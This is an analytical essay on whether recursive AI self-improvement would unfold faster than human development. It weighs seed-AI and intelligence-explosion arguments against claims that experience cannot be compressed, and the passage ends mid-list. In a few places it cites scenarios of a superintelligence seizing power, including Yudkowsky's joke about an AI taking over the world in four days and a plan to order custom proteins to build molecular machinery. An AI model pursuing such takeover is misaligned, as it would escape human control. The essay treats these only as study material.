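# Would AI self-improvement run on a different timescale from human development, and why?

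## What is being compared

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to make better AI, which then helps to make better AI still. The idea predates any system that could attempt it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes two early accounts that differ on timescale. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that programmers write a program simulating a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed, as a first approximation, that the work of educating it would be "much the same as for the human child". In the mid-1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument does not include a comparable period of education.

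A human takes about twenty years to grow from newborn to capable adult. Some writers expect a self-improving program to develop on a quite different timescale, because its owners can give it more computing power, it can read and change its own code, and it has no body that must grow. Others expect a machine mind to need years of experience, as a child does, or to improve no faster than a community of researchers can. Still others think the slowest step in the self-improvement loop sets the pace, however fast the other steps become. All these views compare a machine's timescale with a human one, but neither timescale is as definite as it sounds.

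### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, coined the term "seed AI". In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he defined it as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Such a system would start far below human ability, with crude parts that already worked together as a complete but feeble mind. It would then use whatever intelligence it had to rebuild those parts.

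In this account, people do most of the work at first. The young system can improve only small pieces of itself, and only where the programmers supply a clear measure of success. Later it makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, though they are still better at it or have more time for it. Only after that might progress continue without them. Yudkowsky said explicitly that self-improvement could not make an unintelligent program intelligent, and that it would start to help only once the program had some general intelligence.

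A simpler version has since become common. An undated entry on the discussion forum LessWrong describes seed AI as a general intelligence that starts from a minimal point and recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. This version leaves out the programmers, which is a large omission for a question about timescales, because in the 2002 account the early stages run at the speed of a human programming team.

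"Recursive self-improvement" is the broader term and now the more common one. Yampolskiy reserves it for a system that gets better at getting better. He distinguishes this from a program that rewrites its own code without improving, as some computer viruses do to escape detection, and from ordinary self-improvement, which soon stops producing gains. His example is an optimising program applied to its own code, which might gain 20 per cent in speed on the first pass, 3 per cent on the next, and nothing after a few more. Extra hardware that somebody buys for the system, such as more memory, does not count under his definition, but a system that engineered a faster type of memory would qualify. He also separates direct improvement, where the system makes every change itself, from indirect improvement, where human scientists take part.

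Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *From AGI to ASI*. Their report, written largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is about the passage from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across the board, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would exceed the abilities of large human organisations. It defines recursive self-improvement as AI facilitating its own research and development, where "self" means only that the process feeds back on itself. By that definition, weak loops are arguably running already, because engineers use AI to help design chips, search for better network designs and write research code.

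Today's AI systems are neural networks that companies train and improve, whereas Yudkowsky first imagined a program that rewrites itself. A training run, which often lasts weeks or months, sets the network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Genewein and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which the network first learns to predict a very large body of human-made data, then goes through several more stages of training, and ends with its weights frozen. Developers can still make the trained model more capable by allowing it more computation per question, or by placing it in a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The next large improvement normally comes from a new model. People at the company plan that model, with increasing help from the models they already have, and then pay for the training run.

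The system being compared with human development has changed since 2002. Yudkowsky had in mind one program with a continuous history, for which "growing up" was a natural phrase. In 2026, the system is a succession of models and the organisation that develops them, which resembles a lineage or a research field at least as much as a child.

### The human timetable

Human development is better documented than AI self-improvement. Children usually say their first words at about one year old and have about fifty words by two, according to *Communication milestones for children*, a guide from the British charity Action for Children. In the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's milestones, children speak smoothly by four. *Hearing and Communicative Development* (HDI Learning, 2024), which draws on a list from the US National Institutes of Health, places adult grammar between four and five.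 Fluent speech is therefore largely in place before most children start school.

Abstract reasoning comes later and is harder to date. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that children begin to reason systematically about hypotheses at eleven or twelve, but the age varies a good deal with schooling and the task used to test it. Adulthood has no sharp starting point. Most countries set it by law at eighteen, while older scientific definitions of adolescence end before twenty and more recent ones extend into the mid-twenties.

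The trained researcher may be the more informative endpoint for self-improvement, since improving AI is research work. NCSES's *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients*, a table from the US federal agency that counts doctorates, gives a median age in 2024 of 31.4 across all fields and 30.8 in computer and information sciences. Only 1.5 per cent of that year's doctorate recipients in computing were 25 or younger. Plenty of people do useful AI research without a doctorate, so thirty is a rough figure and probably a little high. Still, a comparison between a machine and a person who can both do AI research should count human development as closer to thirty years than twenty.

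Brain development offers another way to draw the line, one that doesn't fully match the social one. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) collected 4,216 brain scans from nine datasets, covering ages from birth to ninety. They used diffusion imaging scans, which track the movement of water through tissue so that software can reconstruct the fibres connecting brain regions. The team used all the scans to correct for differences between the datasets, but the main analysis included only 3,802 neurotypical people, with one scan each.

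Their result depends on their method. They treated each brain as a network of 90 regions and kept a tenth of the possible connections in every network, so that no age group would stand out merely for having more wiring. They then computed twelve measures of organisation, such as how short the routes between regions are and how cleanly the network divides into modules. Eleven of these changed with age. The team averaged the eleven for each year of life, compressed them into a three-dimensional path, and looked for the ages at which the path changed direction. Because the compression depends on its settings, they repeated it 968 times with different settings. The ages that came up most often were about 9, 32, 66 and 83.

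On average, communication across the whole brain becomes less efficient until age nine, then more efficient until about 32, when the trend reverses again. Mousley and colleagues found that the change at 32 was the strongest of the four turning points, and they describe the period from nine to 32 as adolescent development in the organisation of the brain's network.

These findings are limited because the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people through life. The turning points also depend on the shape of curve the team chose to fit, although those near ten, thirty and eighty held up under most choices. A different measure gives a different age. In *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers*, a marker of myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres, levels off in the brain's outer layer at about 37. Most importantly, the study measured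 the brain's wiring. It is good evidence that the brain keeps developing well past twenty, but it doesn't suggest that competence has to wait until development ends. People of 25 fly aircraft and prove theorems while their networks are still changing.

### Three human clocks

Writers compare AI with several human timescales, including one person's development, biological evolution, and the growth of shared knowledge through writing, teaching, tools and the division of labour. These differ enormously in pace, so the claim that AI is "faster than humans" can be trivially true for one timescale and doubtful for another.

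An example from Yudkowsky shows how much the choice of comparison matters. He notes that over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, brain size relative to the body tripled and the prefrontal region doubled relative to what that brain size would predict, a sixfold gain in all. Under Moore's Law, by which computing power doubles about every eighteen months, a sixfold gain takes 3.9 years. That is more than a million times faster than evolution, but only about five times faster than a twenty-year upbringing. It shows no advantage over the growth of shared knowledge, because Moore's Law is itself the work of human engineers building on what earlier engineers had learned. The figure also measures the quantity of hardware, and Yudkowsky grants that intelligence is more a matter of software.

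Yudkowsky also distinguished these processes by whether the thing doing the improving gets better itself. He called evolution and culture weakly self-improving because gains accumulate and make further gains easier, but whatever produces them stays roughly constant. Natural selection did not become more effective as it produced more intelligent apes, and human knowledge has grown enormously while the brains producing it have hardly changed. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, since improving its design would also make it a better designer. From this contrast, Yudkowsky concluded that the record of human culture cannot guarantee that a seed AI would progress even exponentially at the start, and that it does not limit how fast the AI could progress later.

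Genewein and colleagues offer the most developed mapping between AI self-improvement and human development. They distinguish three mechanisms by which AI could improve itself and pair each with a process that made humans, individually or collectively, more capable.

"Genetic self-improvement" means changing an AI system's instructions and blueprints, which include its code, network design and chips. The human counterpart is genetic evolution. People have had almost no access to their own blueprints, while AI systems have rapid and fine-grained access to theirs, so this mechanism could matter far more for AI than it has for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

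Memetic self-improvement, the counterpart of human culture, works through reusable products of thought such as papers, proofs, software tools and stored notes. One generation's output can become the next generation's training data. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by training on games it played against itself, while its basic design stayed fixed.

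The remaining mechanism, cooperative self-improvement, depends on the division of labour. The report gives the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant book to hand. Groups of AI systems today gain mostly from running many copies at once and rather little from real specialisation, and the report leaves open how much this mechanism will contribute.

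All three human processes in this mapping unfold over many lifetimes, so none of them is a child growing up. The closest machine equivalent to an upbringing is probably the training run, in which a given design learns much as a given brain learns from twenty years of experience. The match is loose, because a newborn's brain already has structure from evolution, while a network at the start of training has very little. On this reading, whether AI "develops" faster than a person is a question about training and learning, while whether AI *improves itself* faster is a question about successive designs. The human comparison for successive designs is evolution or, more fairly, the research community that designs AI now. Some of the dispute over timescales comes from people answering one of these questions with evidence about the other.

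### Calendar time and subjective time

"Time" can also mean two things. Calendar time is what an outside clock measures. Subjective time is the amount of step-by-step thought or experience a mind has had, however much calendar time has passed. Using the term doesn't imply that the machine feels anything.

Suppose a mind works exactly as a person's does but runs 100 times faster. It would live through twenty subjective years in 73 calendar days. The claim that a machine mind needs twenty years of experience to mature is therefore compatible with the prediction that one will mature within three months.

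The same speedup makes every wait longer for the fast mind. If it orders a part that takes a week to arrive, nearly two subjective years pass before delivery. Faster thinking shortens only the parts of development that consist of thought, or of experience that can also be sped up.

Running many copies differs from running one mind quickly. A hundred copies working side by side at human speed for 73 days also accumulate twenty years of experience, but no copy has lived longer than 73 days, and the total amounts to a twenty-year education only if the copies can pool what they learn. Yudkowsky blurs this distinction when he writes that programmers may have more subjective time than the AI either because the AI is slow or because there are many programmers, since the second reason adds up time across people. The useful sense of subjective time for a comparison with growing up is the narrower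 one, a single mind's own sequence of thought and experience.

Two more terms describe the improvement loop. Generation time is the calendar time one round of the loop takes, from one system to the improved system that does the next round. Doubling time is the time a chosen measure of capability takes to double. It depends on both the length of a cycle and the gain per cycle, so a doubling every four months could come from one large step or from four monthly steps of about 19 per cent each. Both differ in kind from the twenty years of a human upbringing, which is the time from a starting point to a finished adult. Setting a doubling time of a few months beside a childhood of two decades compares a rate with a duration. The contrast means little unless we know what level of ability the doublings started from and what level would count as grown up.

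### Does the timescale differ, and what makes it differ?

The claim about seed AI thus raises two separate questions. The first is whether AI self-improvement runs on a different timescale from human development. Evidence on this can be fairly direct, once it is clear which human timescale is meant and whether the time is calendar or subjective. The second is what causes any difference. More computing power, access to one's own code and the absence of a growing body are separate properties, and a system could have any of them without the others. For example, a person given perfect access to their own neurons would still have a body that took years to grow. A neural network has no body to grow, but it may be nearly as unable as a person to read what its own connections mean.

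Speed alone is not enough to identify its cause. Today's AI systems acquired all of these properties together, along with others that the original argument did not stress, such as large budgets and thousands of human researchers. If a company releases a new model every few months because it has bought more chips, the timescale has changed, but that does not strengthen the case for self-rewriting code.

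## The view that a self-improving program would develop far faster than a person

As early as 1951, Turing expected machine minds to develop quickly. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, quotes his opinion that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1950, Turing had likened the work of teaching a machine to that of teaching a child. The two remarks are consistent if the machine learns slowly at first and then improves rapidly.

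In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966; later writers usually date the paper to 1965) called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. He thought that such a machine's skill at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off the intelligence explosion.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human being, so it doesn't cover how long such a machine would take to build or teach. It also doesn't specify how fast the machine would improve. A machine could meet his definition, design one slightly better successor, and find nothing further to improve. Later writers tried to fill these gaps by listing ways a software mind might outpace a brain, and by asking how much each improvement would contribute to the next.

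### Ten advantages of a mind in software

The third part of Yudkowsky's 2002 paper lists ten potential advantages of "minds-in-general" over human minds. He treated it as a separate question whether any actual AI project could achieve them. The last column below sorts the advantages by what they would speed up, which Yudkowsky did not do. This sorting matters for timescales because a mind could think quickly and still learn slowly.

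| Advantage | What it would allow | What it speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A sense for code | Perceiving the structure of a program as directly as people see shapes | Redesign |
| Blending of deliberate and automatic thought | Running simple reasoning on faster, cut-down processes | Thinking, and some learning |
| Better introspection | Observing and altering one's own concepts, memories and attention | Learning and redesign |
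| Extra hardware | Spreading onto more or faster computers | Thinking |
| "Agglomerativity" | Sharing thoughts, memories and skills directly with other AIs | Learning |
| Hardware with different strengths | Exact calculation, and complete records of one's own operation | Thinking and redesign |
| Fast serial steps | Billions of steps in sequence each second, against about 200 for a neuron | Thinking |
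| Freedom from evolution's leftovers | Doing without drives such as boredom | Nothing directly, but it leaves more working hours |
| Whatever evolution missed | Making several changes at once, where evolution needs each step to pay for itself | Redesign |
| Recursive self-enhancement | Using each improvement to find more | Redesign |

People who say that a computer would think faster usually have its fast serial steps in mind. Yudkowsky's claim was more careful. A brain runs an enormous number of slow parts at once, and an AI would have to spend much of its serial speed imitating them. He therefore expected that simple, routine reasoning might run orders of magnitude faster, but said only that an AI's full intelligence might outpace human deliberation, given enough hardware or optimisation. He also warned that the strengths of ordinary computers might not carry over, because a real AI would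 be made of programs much as a person is made of cells, and need not share the traits of its parts. Early chatbots, for example, got long multiplications wrong on chips that multiply perfectly.

On redesign, he argued that an AI could outdo people at programming before it matched them in general. He compared human programmers to blind painters, because people have no sense organ for code. Even an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster without understanding them, can beat a programmer at low-level detail because it does far more work in the same time. Experiments with self-editing programs are needed to find out whether that advantage extends to designing minds.

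The list covers learning least. In the same paper, Yudkowsky counted "years of real-world experience" among the things people had and the AI of 2002 lacked. Sharing skills directly would let a new AI skip its education, but another AI would have to acquire those skills first.

Yudkowsky concluded that there was no reason to expect an AI to spend long near human ability. Human intelligence is the first level at which evolution produced a species able to study the question, and it would be a strange coincidence if a limit on all minds were exactly there. This is a good argument against a natural barrier at the human level, but a weaker one against a barrier that people create. Today's systems may face the second kind because their training begins with human-made data.

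### Fast and accelerating are separate claims

The case that emerges from Good and Yudkowsky has five premises:

1. A mind in software can think or learn in less calendar time than a brain needs for the same thing.
2. Such a mind can do the work of designing minds, including improved versions of itself.
3. A more capable mind is a better designer of minds.
4. Each improvement opens the way to enough new improvements to reach the next one.
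5. No slow step outside the mind, such as building a factory, fixes the length of each round.

On this view, a seed AI would go from feeble to superhuman in far less time than a person takes to grow up, improving faster as it went.

Faster thinking and learning are enough to put a program on a different timescale from a person. Whether its development also accelerates, with each doubling of ability taking less calendar time than the last, depends on whether greater ability makes it better at design. Suppose a machine researcher works 100 times as fast as a person and doubles the quality of its designs every two years of its own time. A doubling then takes 7.3 calendar days. If its successors run no faster, and each doubling needs as much of their time as the last, the interval stays at 7.3 days, so development is very fast but does not accelerate. A loop that accelerates from the start could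 still be slow. If it needs ten years for its first round, five for its second and two and a half for its third, it will have completed only two rounds after fifteen years, when a child is in secondary school.

Yudkowsky gave a famous version of this argument in 1996, in which progress accelerates. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes it and traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff. If computing speeds double every two years, and the researchers responsible are themselves programs, then each doubling takes two years of the researchers' own time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. The intervals add up to four years, with no limit on the number of doublings in that time. The argument doesn't make the researchers more intelligent, only faster. Progress accelerates because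 their speed determines how soon the next increase in speed arrives, and because the argument assumes that making a faster chip consists entirely of thought.

The premise that each improvement leads to enough others is the hardest to establish. In 2002 Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder and asked whether reaching one rung reveals enough opportunities to reach the next. He admitted he had no idea where open-ended improvement would begin or how fast progress would be after that. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares the problem to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron gives rise to in a round of fission. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below. For AI, the counterpart of k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible.

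If k is below 1, self-improvement levels off. Suppose an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w), which the AI then adds to its next effort. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first pass yields 6.908, the second yields 6.915, and later passes stay at 6.915 to three decimal places. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that world output would double at intervals of between a month and a year. Even this middle case is far faster than any growth in human economic history, and it does not require a single AI that pulls far ahead of the rest.

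Yudkowsky favoured a k well above 1, because an AI could invest its gains in larger, faster or better-designed brains, which no human society has been able to do. He also cited evolution, since later gains in hominid intelligence did not seem to take exponentially more selection than earlier ones. He called his short version of that evidence "incredibly oversimplified", and a handful of fossil species is weak evidence for a growth rate.

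The reactor also shows why k alone does not determine the timescale. Enrico Fermi's first pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Its output could grow only with the help of the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster, purely because the delay between rounds would have been shorter.

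### Why component speeds mislead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the speed of brains with that of computer hardware, a comparison now common in arguments for a faster timescale. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, or ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while computers can send them at up to the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second.

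A ratio of ten million would not shrink a twenty-year upbringing to about a minute, because a processor does very little work in one clock tick. Hutter reports estimates that the brain, by running a vast number of connections at once, can do between one million billion and ten million billion arithmetic operations a second. At the upper figure, a two-gigahertz processor that did one operation per tick would need about 58 days to do one second of the brain's work. The machine catches up only when its owner adds processors, so the useful comparison is how much computing the owner can afford.

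A learner's progress also depends on how much it learns from each example and how soon it finds out whether it was right, neither of which clock rate measures. Chess shows that skill does not depend on speed alone. Yudkowsky notes that Garry Kasparov could compete with IBM's Deep Blue while examining a couple of moves a second to the machine's many millions. Thanks to better methods, a later program, Deep Rybka, played far better than Kasparov with 2.8 billion operations a second, a tiny fraction of the brain's estimated capacity.

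Signal speed mainly affects how large a mind can be. The fastest nerve impulses take a little under a thousandth of a second to cross ten centimetres of brain, and light travels 250 kilometres in the same time. A machine far larger than a skull could therefore still work as one mind, but we cannot infer from this how quickly it would learn.

### What faster thought is worth

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked how much a mind would gain from thinking faster. He attributed the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first mostly to time, because discoveries had to come one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity. He called this "serial causal depth" and thought extra people were a poor substitute for it. Intel, for example, has not simply doubled the pace of its new chips by hiring twice as many researchers.

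Computers can perform a great many steps in sequence. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most a hundred sequential steps, though billions of neurons may take part. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one statement every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion statements. A 2013 processor performs about a hundred trillion steps in a day. Each step does far less than a spoken sentence, so the comparison shows only that there is room for fast thought. Yudkowsky also suspected that people do little sequential thinking over the years. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that the thoughts behind sixteen years of change in his own views would fill about twenty days.

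He took two objections seriously. The first was that the first advanced AI might already use so much of the world's hardware that nobody could easily speed it up, and he could not rule this out. The second was that fast thought might be of little use without equally fast instruments. Mathematicians wait mainly for their own ideas, but astronomers who thought twice as fast would, he said, only grow more frustrated waiting for telescope time. He believed that most research was closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, whereas nobody would leave a particle accelerator idle overnight.

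Better instruments are slow to build, and Yudkowsky allowed that waiting for them could slow self-improvement, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. He thought a superintelligence might avoid this wait by predicting protein structures through thought alone, ordering custom proteins from a laboratory and using them to build molecular machinery. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since made structure prediction routine for many proteins, but the molecular machinery has not followed. AlphaFold also had to be trained on structures that experimenters took decades to collect. This suggests that the route from prediction to construction has more slow steps than Yudkowsky allowed for, though it does not refute him, since AlphaFold is not a superintelligence.

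By 2013 he had also abandoned the argument he first made in 1996, at seventeen. He still expected very fast thinking at some stage, but he no longer thought hardware speed would keep driving an intelligence explosion, because chip factories take too long to build and processors had gained little serial speed since 2004. An AI could improve sooner by finding better algorithms or spreading onto existing machines. He kept his prediction of a rapid rise but now attributed it to better design instead of faster chips.

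Yudkowsky also argues that every scientist spends many years learning what other scientists already know because people can pass on knowledge only through slow channels such as speech. In 1999 Kasparov played a chess game against a team of thousands on the internet and won after four months. Yudkowsky pointed out that the team could not copy one good player's skill to the others. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example.

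A computer can copy a trained mind as easily as any other file. If the first capable machine took twenty years to educate, the second might take an afternoon. Copying would greatly reduce the time needed to educate a population of AIs, but it would not speed up the education of the first one or of any new design that had to learn from the beginning.

### How an AI might gain expertise faster

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses research on human experts to examine learning speed. He describes expertise as mental representations, the patterns a firefighter or chess player uses to recognize what matters in a situation and predict what will probably happen next. People build these representations through practice with feedback, so experience helps much less where feedback is poor. One survey he cites lists weather forecasters and chess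 masters among the professions that perform well, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. An AI's learning speed should also vary between fields, depending on the quality of feedback.

Sotala distinguishes learning in less time from learning with less data. As an example of the first, he gives AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind had trained its various versions for perhaps a year in total, while Lee had played professionally since 1995, which suggests a twenty-fold advantage in time. The example is limited as evidence about development, because AlphaGo learned only Go and went through far more games than a person could in a lifetime, by studying recorded games and playing against itself.

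His case that an AI could learn from less data rests mainly on differences between people. Child prodigies reach the standard of adult professionals with far less practice, and fast learners tend to have good working memory and attention. Human brains are also limited by factors unrelated to the value of further intelligence, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that neurons consume. An AI free of those limits might learn from less experience than any human needs. This is plausible, but he does not estimate the size of the gain.

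The AI researcher Bill Hibbard objects that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that recorded material can also provide feedback. Chess players spend more time studying grandmasters' published games than playing opponents. They predict the next move, check what the grandmaster played and work out what they missed. He suggests that an AI could learn about social life similarly from forums, videos and emails, though he accepts that physics would probably need new experiments. Companies later trained large language models to predict the next piece of human writing, and the breadth of what those models learned is good evidence for his reply.

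Sotala concluded in a preprint that an AI could conceivably become a dominant actor within days or weeks. He based this on finding no practical lower limit on the time required, which is much weaker than a positive reason to expect so short a time. He dropped the sentence about days and weeks from the abstract of his revised manuscript, but kept the more modest claim in its introduction that rapid development "cannot be ruled out".

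### The same speed-up from inside and outside

How fast a mind seems to develop also depends on who is watching. Hutter imagines a society of minds in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, and a childhood still takes twenty years by their own clocks. If they could see the real world, people there would seem to slow down, while people looking in would see the inhabitants become too fast to follow. In the extreme case, an endless future for the inhabitants could fit into a finite stretch of outside time without making any of them more intelligent, so Hutter concludes that an explosion in speed is not necessarily an explosion in intelligence.

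The result changes if only the minds speed up. They have more time to reflect on each observation, but they receive fewer observations for each hour of thought. Hutter expects this to improve their decisions, probably up to some limit. Even a very fast thinker can extract only so much from a given amount of information. An AI that must learn from the physical world is in this position. If the extra computing power is used to add more minds, no individual thinks faster, though the society may produce inventions sooner as measured by an outside clock.

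Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a joke in which an AI that has taken over the world in four days complains that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins to arrive. Those figures imply a mind running about 1.8 million times as fast as a person's, so the AI would spend most of the takeover waiting, even though it would seem sudden to everyone else.

Hutter and Yudkowsky disagree about where improvement would come from. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms, while Yudkowsky expects algorithms to provide most of the gain. Neither offers a measurement. A seed AI could improve about as fast as it can write and test new software if Yudkowsky is right, but only as fast as somebody supplies more computing power if Hutter is.

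### The forecast for 2005 to 2020

In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, but none did. Good had also predicted too early a date. The entry *I. J. Good* on SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions, quotes his view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

Both failures are evidence about arrival dates. The advantages of a mind in software apply once somebody has built one, so they can't be used to predict how long building it will take. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper describes a working general system as "a heroic feat in itself", yet his forecast a year earlier allowed as little as four years for building one.

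The missed dates do not test the claim about pace, which concerns what happens once a program can substantially improve its own design. No program reached that point between 2005 and 2020. Similarly, Fermi could have been wrong about how many layers of uranium his pile needed and still been right about how quickly its output would double.

The failed forecast is still a reason for some caution. Someone who underestimated the difficulty of the early improvements may also have underestimated the difficulty of the later ones, and the case for acceleration depends on the later ones being manageable. To test that case directly, researchers would need to know how long each of several completed rounds of self-improvement took and how large a gain it produced.

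## The view that a machine mind would need years, as people do

There are two main arguments that a self-improving machine would develop on something closer to a human schedule. The first is that competence comes from lived experience, which nobody can hurry. The second is that a single mind, however quickly it matures, adds little to what thousands of others discover. Critics of a rapid takeoff often make both arguments, but a person can accept one and reject the other. In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) made the second argument but expected computers to get through a human lifetime of learning in weeks.

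### Turing's child machine

Turing's plan to program a child's mind and then teach it was a way to save labour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people would need fifty years to write an adult mind directly, provided they discarded nothing. Hall points out that bringing up a child takes a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years. That is less than 1 per cent of the programmers' combined 3,000 years of work.

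Turing supposed that educating the machine would take its teachers about as much work as educating a child, but he did not argue that a machine needs twenty years to learn. A human teacher would still impose something like that schedule, because a fast pupil has to wait for the teacher to finish each sentence.

Turing thought the first child machine would probably be poor. The experimenters would have to build a machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this search to evolution, with the machine's structure in place of hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, since survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change likely to fix it, instead of waiting for a random mutation.

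It was reasonable to hope that experimenters would find a good design faster than evolution did, but their search could still be slow. If they could judge a design only after a twenty-year education, trying ten designs in sequence would take two centuries. They could shorten the search by teaching several machines at once or abandoning poor learners early. The length of the education would still matter far more to people searching for a better design than to people who already had a good one.

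Some later developers took the idea of a machine childhood literally. The American magazine Reason (2007) described IBM's Joshua Blue project, which aimed to give a machine the abilities of a three-year-old. The project's leader, Sam Adams, consulted research on child development before starting and believed that the only path to general intelligence was the one people had taken.

### Experience that nobody can compress

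The best-known statement of the argument from experience is in Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010). Ana Alvarado has spent years raising Jax, a "digient", or digital creature, that lives in a virtual world and learns much as a child does. She asks a company that wants superhuman AI to pay for moving the digients to a newer platform. One of the company's researchers asks how many generations it would take to find a digient with Turing's gifts. Raising the first generation has already taken so long that the software they live in is obsolete. Ana concludes that the common sense people gain from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to acquire, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

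A story can state an argument clearly, but its events are not evidence. When one digient writes a program no better than any other beginner's, for example, that shows only what Chiang finds plausible. He seems to hold the view outside the story too. According to *Life experience is incompressible*, a set of notes on his talk to a Santa Fe Institute working group, he argued that there are no shortcuts to life experience and that a learner cannot get from unintelligent things what it gets from dealing with intelligent beings.

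Ana's phrase comes from computer science, where a string of symbols is algorithmically incompressible if no program shorter than the string can produce it. The first billion digits of pi are compressible, because a short program can print them, while a record of a billion fair coin tosses almost certainly is not. She claims that the lessons of a life resemble the coin tosses, so no shorter course of study would leave a learner with the same judgement.

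Even if Ana is right, her claim sets a minimum for subjective time, not calendar time, and she relies on that difference in her own sales pitch. Once there are enough digients to form a society, she says, the company could run that society at "hothouse speeds". Until then the digients depend on interaction with people, which happens only at human speed. Their upbringing is slow for the same reason as the education of Turing's machine.

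The strict claim about the amount of experience needed is also doubtful. Most days resemble other days, and much of education condenses what other people went through. A student can learn calculus in a year or two, though mathematicians took most of two centuries to put it on a firm footing. Chiang could answer that judgement, unlike methods, can't be passed on this way, and that reading about being lied to is a poor substitute for being lied to. That is plausible for some kinds of judgement. But Sotala's work on expertise suggests that practice builds judgement only where feedback is good, so years alone are a poor measure of it.

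Chiang grants that anyone could take a snapshot of a digient's experience and copy it without limit. Ana thinks each copy would deserve some respect, since it would remember a whole life. But self-improvement depends on new kinds of mind, and copying doesn't help with those. If every redesigned mind had to grow up from scratch, each round of self-improvement would take decades, and ordinary human research would be faster. The argument from experience is therefore strongest if a new design cannot inherit what the old one learned.

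If the argument is right, systems that developers train in months should do well at tasks where recorded knowledge is enough and badly at tasks where people rely on judgement built up over years. More computing power should not close that gap, and each substantial redesign should require another long period of live experience. If a system became a competent all-round colleague after a few months of training, the claim that a machine mind needs years of calendar time would be false. The claim that it needs a large amount of experience could still be true if those months contained more material than anyone could take in during a lifetime.

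### Why one mind may not be enough

Hall did not think growing up was the main obstacle. He predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, a machine of the same price would run it 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. The AI could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output, with all the learning and growth that entails, in a couple of weeks. The 1,000-fold figure assumes that computing power doubles every year. If it doubled every eighteen months, the speed-up would be about 100-fold and the lifetime's output would take several months.

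He was less sure that such a mind could keep improving itself. Many AI researchers called the belief that a machine could do so without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt had eventually stopped making progress. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest, but both stalled after a promising start. Examples from nature were not encouraging either. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and a person learns rapidly in childhood and then settles into a fairly stable understanding of the world. There is also a theoretical difficulty, because any learner needs built-in assumptions about what patterns to expect, and stronger assumptions make it learn faster but over a narrower range.

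Hall found one exception, the scientific community. An individual scientist may hold the wrong assumptions for a lifetime, but a community can try many sets of assumptions and keep the ones that work. He saw no upper limit on what science could learn this way. He concluded that AIs could improve themselves without limit, but only once there was a community of them at the level of research scientists. Any takeoff would therefore be slower than many people imagined.

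Hall also expected the preparation to take time. People need about a decade after growing up to become expert in a field, and engineers need years to turn a theory into working software. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that language models could do well. That removes one of the delays Hall expected, but it doesn't show that a few good machine programmers could replace a scientific community.

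### Hall's estimate of the rate

Hall put numbers on the argument in a talk at AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and repeated them in an essay, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). His estimate has four steps:

1. About 1 per cent of Americans are scientists or engineers, and about 1 per cent of those work in fields related to cognitive science. That makes 30,000 people who are improving AI.
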